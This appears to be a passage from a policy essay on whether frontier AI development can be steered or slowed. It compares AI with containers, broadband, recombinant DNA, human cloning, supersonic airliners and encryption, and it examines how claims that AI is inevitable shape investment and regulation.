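A more direct reply is that people control what AI systems need to improve themselves. Companies decide how much research to hand over to the systems, which run on chips in data centers that somebody owns and supplies with power. Lawmakers also don't have to predict what models will be able to do, because they can give a regulator the power to act quickly when tests find a danger. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models without a new law.

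Self-improvement therefore leaves AI steerable for now, but it makes waiting riskier. If AI systems come to do most of the research, fewer people will understand the models well enough to set sensible limits. Rhodes fears that governments will regulate only after a catastrophe, and faster progress would leave less time between the first warning and the damage.

### Containers, broadband and frontier AI compared

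AI is easier to steer than the technologies of globalization in some respects and harder in others.

| | Containers | Broadband | Frontier AI | Effect on steering AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of builders | Many shipping lines and ports | Often one dominant telephone company per country | Roughly a dozen companies, mostly American and Chinese | Easier |
| Concentration of suppliers | Many firms could make boxes and cranes | Several makers of network equipment | One main manufacturer of the best chips | Easier |
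| Need for shared standards | High | High | Low | Harder |
| Gain from adopting alone | Small | Moderate | Large | Harder |
| Speed | 122 countries in 17 years | France's telephone exchanges in 8 years | New leading models every few months | Harder |
| Reversibility | Hard to change once ports had bought equipment | Governments can filter or cut connections | Companies can withdraw their own services, but nobody can recall a downloaded model | Easier for closed models, harder for open ones |
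| Type of harm | Mostly lost jobs in particular places | Lost jobs and loss of privacy | Also accidents and attacks that could cross borders | Harder to repair, but a stronger reason to act early |

The supply of chips is the biggest advantage for anyone who wants to steer AI. Nvidia designs most of the chips that American developers use, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's best ones. TSMC in turn depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced type to China. A few governments can therefore influence how much computing power almost everyone else gets, while nobody had such control over shipping containers.

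Concentration also gives those few companies political influence. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 but soon returned to the job, and Riley reports that senior American officials intervened directly to reinstate him. A government that depends so heavily on one supplier may hesitate to restrict that supplier's sales.

Container shipping was easier to steer because the owners of ships, trucks and ports had to agree on a standard size, and governments could influence the negotiations. AI companies don't need such an agreement, because a model can write software or answer questions even if no other company uses one like it. This also explains why a company can gain a lot from adopting AI even if no others do. A law firm can save money with AI on the day it subscribes, whereas a container port was useless without another one at the far end of the route.

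The best open-weight models are still some months behind the leading ones, and that gap limits what rules for the leading companies can achieve. Suppose the gap is six months and a leading company finds that its new model can attack power grids. Keeping that model off the market gives grid operators about six months to repair their defenses before anyone can download a similar model. This is useful, but it's much less than the one or two years Amodei wants.

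A slowdown by the leaders might widen that window, though, if the developers of open models rely heavily on distillation, because they would have less to copy until the stronger models came out. If they mostly make their own advances, they would catch up. Whether American companies can slow AI down on their own therefore depends partly on how much distillation has helped Chinese companies, which officials and industry sources disagree about.

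### Restraint in biology and aviation

People have held back technologies before, and some of these cases resemble AI more closely than the shipping container does. Thierry's thread lists about ten. Three are particularly useful because the restraint lasted for different reasons in each.

#### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* about the new technique of joining DNA from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, into bacteria that might spread.

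Researchers generally complied. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The following year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines. It relaxed them over the next few years as scientists came to think most experiments were safer than they had feared. Scientists later used the technique to make insulin for diabetics, which American regulators approved in 1982.

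The pause held because it was short and narrow, and because the people asking for it were among the few who could do the experiments. They had no product to launch that year. Most American laboratories also depended on NIH money, so they could lose their funding if they ignored the guidelines.

Frontier AI also has few developers, and in 2026 the heads of several of them said they wanted to slow down. But they have products to sell and investors to satisfy, and no public agency pays for most of their work. A pause on a few dangerous kinds of AI research would be closer to the 1974 letter than a general slowdown would. Even then, someone would have to penalize violations of the rules, as the NIH did.

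#### Human cloning

The birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996 made it plausible that scientists could clone a person. Many countries banned them from trying. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, opened a treaty against human cloning in 1998, and Britain passed its own law in 2001. Thierry points out that thirty years after Dolly, there is still no credible case of a cloned human.

Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning is an exception, but they attribute it to the slow reward. Even a country that wanted clones for economic or military purposes would wait decades for them to grow up. That delay is a good part of the explanation, but cloning was also very likely to fail. The scientists who made Dolly the sheep started with 277 reconstructed eggs and got one lamb. A doctor who tried to clone a person would risk the child's health and their own career for very little profit.

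AI in general does not meet these conditions, because it is immediately useful and earns a lot of money. Certain uses do meet them, such as helping someone design a deadly virus, which most people find abhorrent and few honest customers would miss. A ban on such uses resembles the ban on cloning much more than a ban on all AI would. But the same model may also help with ordinary medical research.

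#### Supersonic airliners

In the 1960s many people in aviation expected that passengers would soon fly faster than sound. By the end of the decade, 26 airlines had reserved 122 of the supersonic airliners that Boeing was designing. The American government was paying for most of the project, and when Congress ended the funding in March 1971, Boeing gave up. Two years later the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over the United States because of the noise.

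Britain and France continued with Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but airlines flew only 14 of the planes. The United States did not have to follow its rivals, because Concorde gave them no great advantage. Concorde burned a lot of fuel to carry about 100 passengers, and slower jets took people to the same places far more cheaply.

The restriction on supersonic flying held partly because nobody can hide a sonic boom, and the people who heard it could complain to Congress. Data centers are also hard to hide, and local opposition to AI has had the most effect there. But Congress cannot stop the development of AI just by ending a subsidy, because private investors pay for most of it. For many tasks, AI may also have no cheaper substitute that is nearly as good, as ordinary jets were for supersonic ones.

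According to Thierry, the American government is now easing its 53-year-old supersonic flight ban for aircraft quiet enough to pass a noise test. The ban therefore gave manufacturers a reason to design quieter planes, and it may change supersonic travel more than it prevents it.

#### Restrictions that failed

Two historical cases also support Barnett and colleagues. In the early nineteenth century Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but people smuggled the designs abroad. In the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption as a weapon and tried to make companies build in a way for officials to read messages. The policy collapsed within five years because encryption software had spread around the world through the internet.

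Encryption software is a very good comparison for an open-weight model after its release, because anyone can copy the file and no inspector can count the copies. The comparison works poorly for training a new frontier model, since a programmer could write an encryption program on an ordinary computer but nobody can yet train a frontier model on one. Governments therefore have their best chance of influencing a model before its developer publishes it.

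### Does calling AI inevitable help make it so?

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe prominent debates about AI's future as philosophical disagreements about history and how technology changes, more than disputes over material facts. Someone who believes that nobody could have stopped the steam engine will tend to think the same of AI.

People may also call something inevitable because it serves their interests. In *The Unbearable Bleakness of "Inevitability"*, Westervelt (2026), a climate journalist, reports being told for a decade, often by people with a stake in making it true, that the world must rely on capturing carbon from the air. Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, advises readers to ask who benefits if others believe a prediction, particularly one from an executive whose company is about to sell shares.

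Mechanize has an interest of this kind. Its essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago finds this contradictory, since nobody should need to recruit for something that will happen anyway. This is a little unfair, because someone can believe an event is certain and still want it sooner, or want to profit from it. An interest in a claim also does not make it false, and companies have commercial interests whether they warn about AI's dangers or deny them.

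But the belief can still affect the outcome. An investor who thinks full automation is coming will pay for the chips that bring it closer. An engineer with doubts may take the job because they think someone else would do it anyway. A legislator may see no point in spending two years on a bill. The two governments in the example will each race if they expect the other to, even if they could have agreed on inspections, and afterwards the race will seem to have been unavoidable.

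Ordinary users may accept the prediction for less idealistic reasons. MIT Technology Review suggests that people find it comforting to think the future is already settled, because then they only have to find a good place in it. Dotson (2015) points to a political drawback, connecting the belief that certain technologies are unavoidable with a willingness to leave decisions about them to experts and companies.

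Nobody has measured how strongly such beliefs affect the development of AI, and earlier technologies give mixed evidence. In the 1960s airlines and governments were confident about supersonic travel, but the planes were still expensive to fly. Experts expected little from the container, but it spread anyway. Belief probably matters most when people need to act together, as in an agreement to slow down, and least when a technology is too expensive or so useful that buyers will adopt it whatever others do.

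People can also change their minds about what they had accepted as permanent. Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* gives the example of smartphones, which came to seem a fact of life for teenagers until evidence of harm to their mental health led school districts across the United States to ban them. The bans changed where and when those teenagers could use their phones, but most of them still own one, and the phones are still on sale.

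Someone who thinks a technology can't be stopped doesn't have to accept every condition that comes with it. The dockworkers' leader Harry Bridges thought machines on the docks couldn't be stopped, but he still won his members a guaranteed income.
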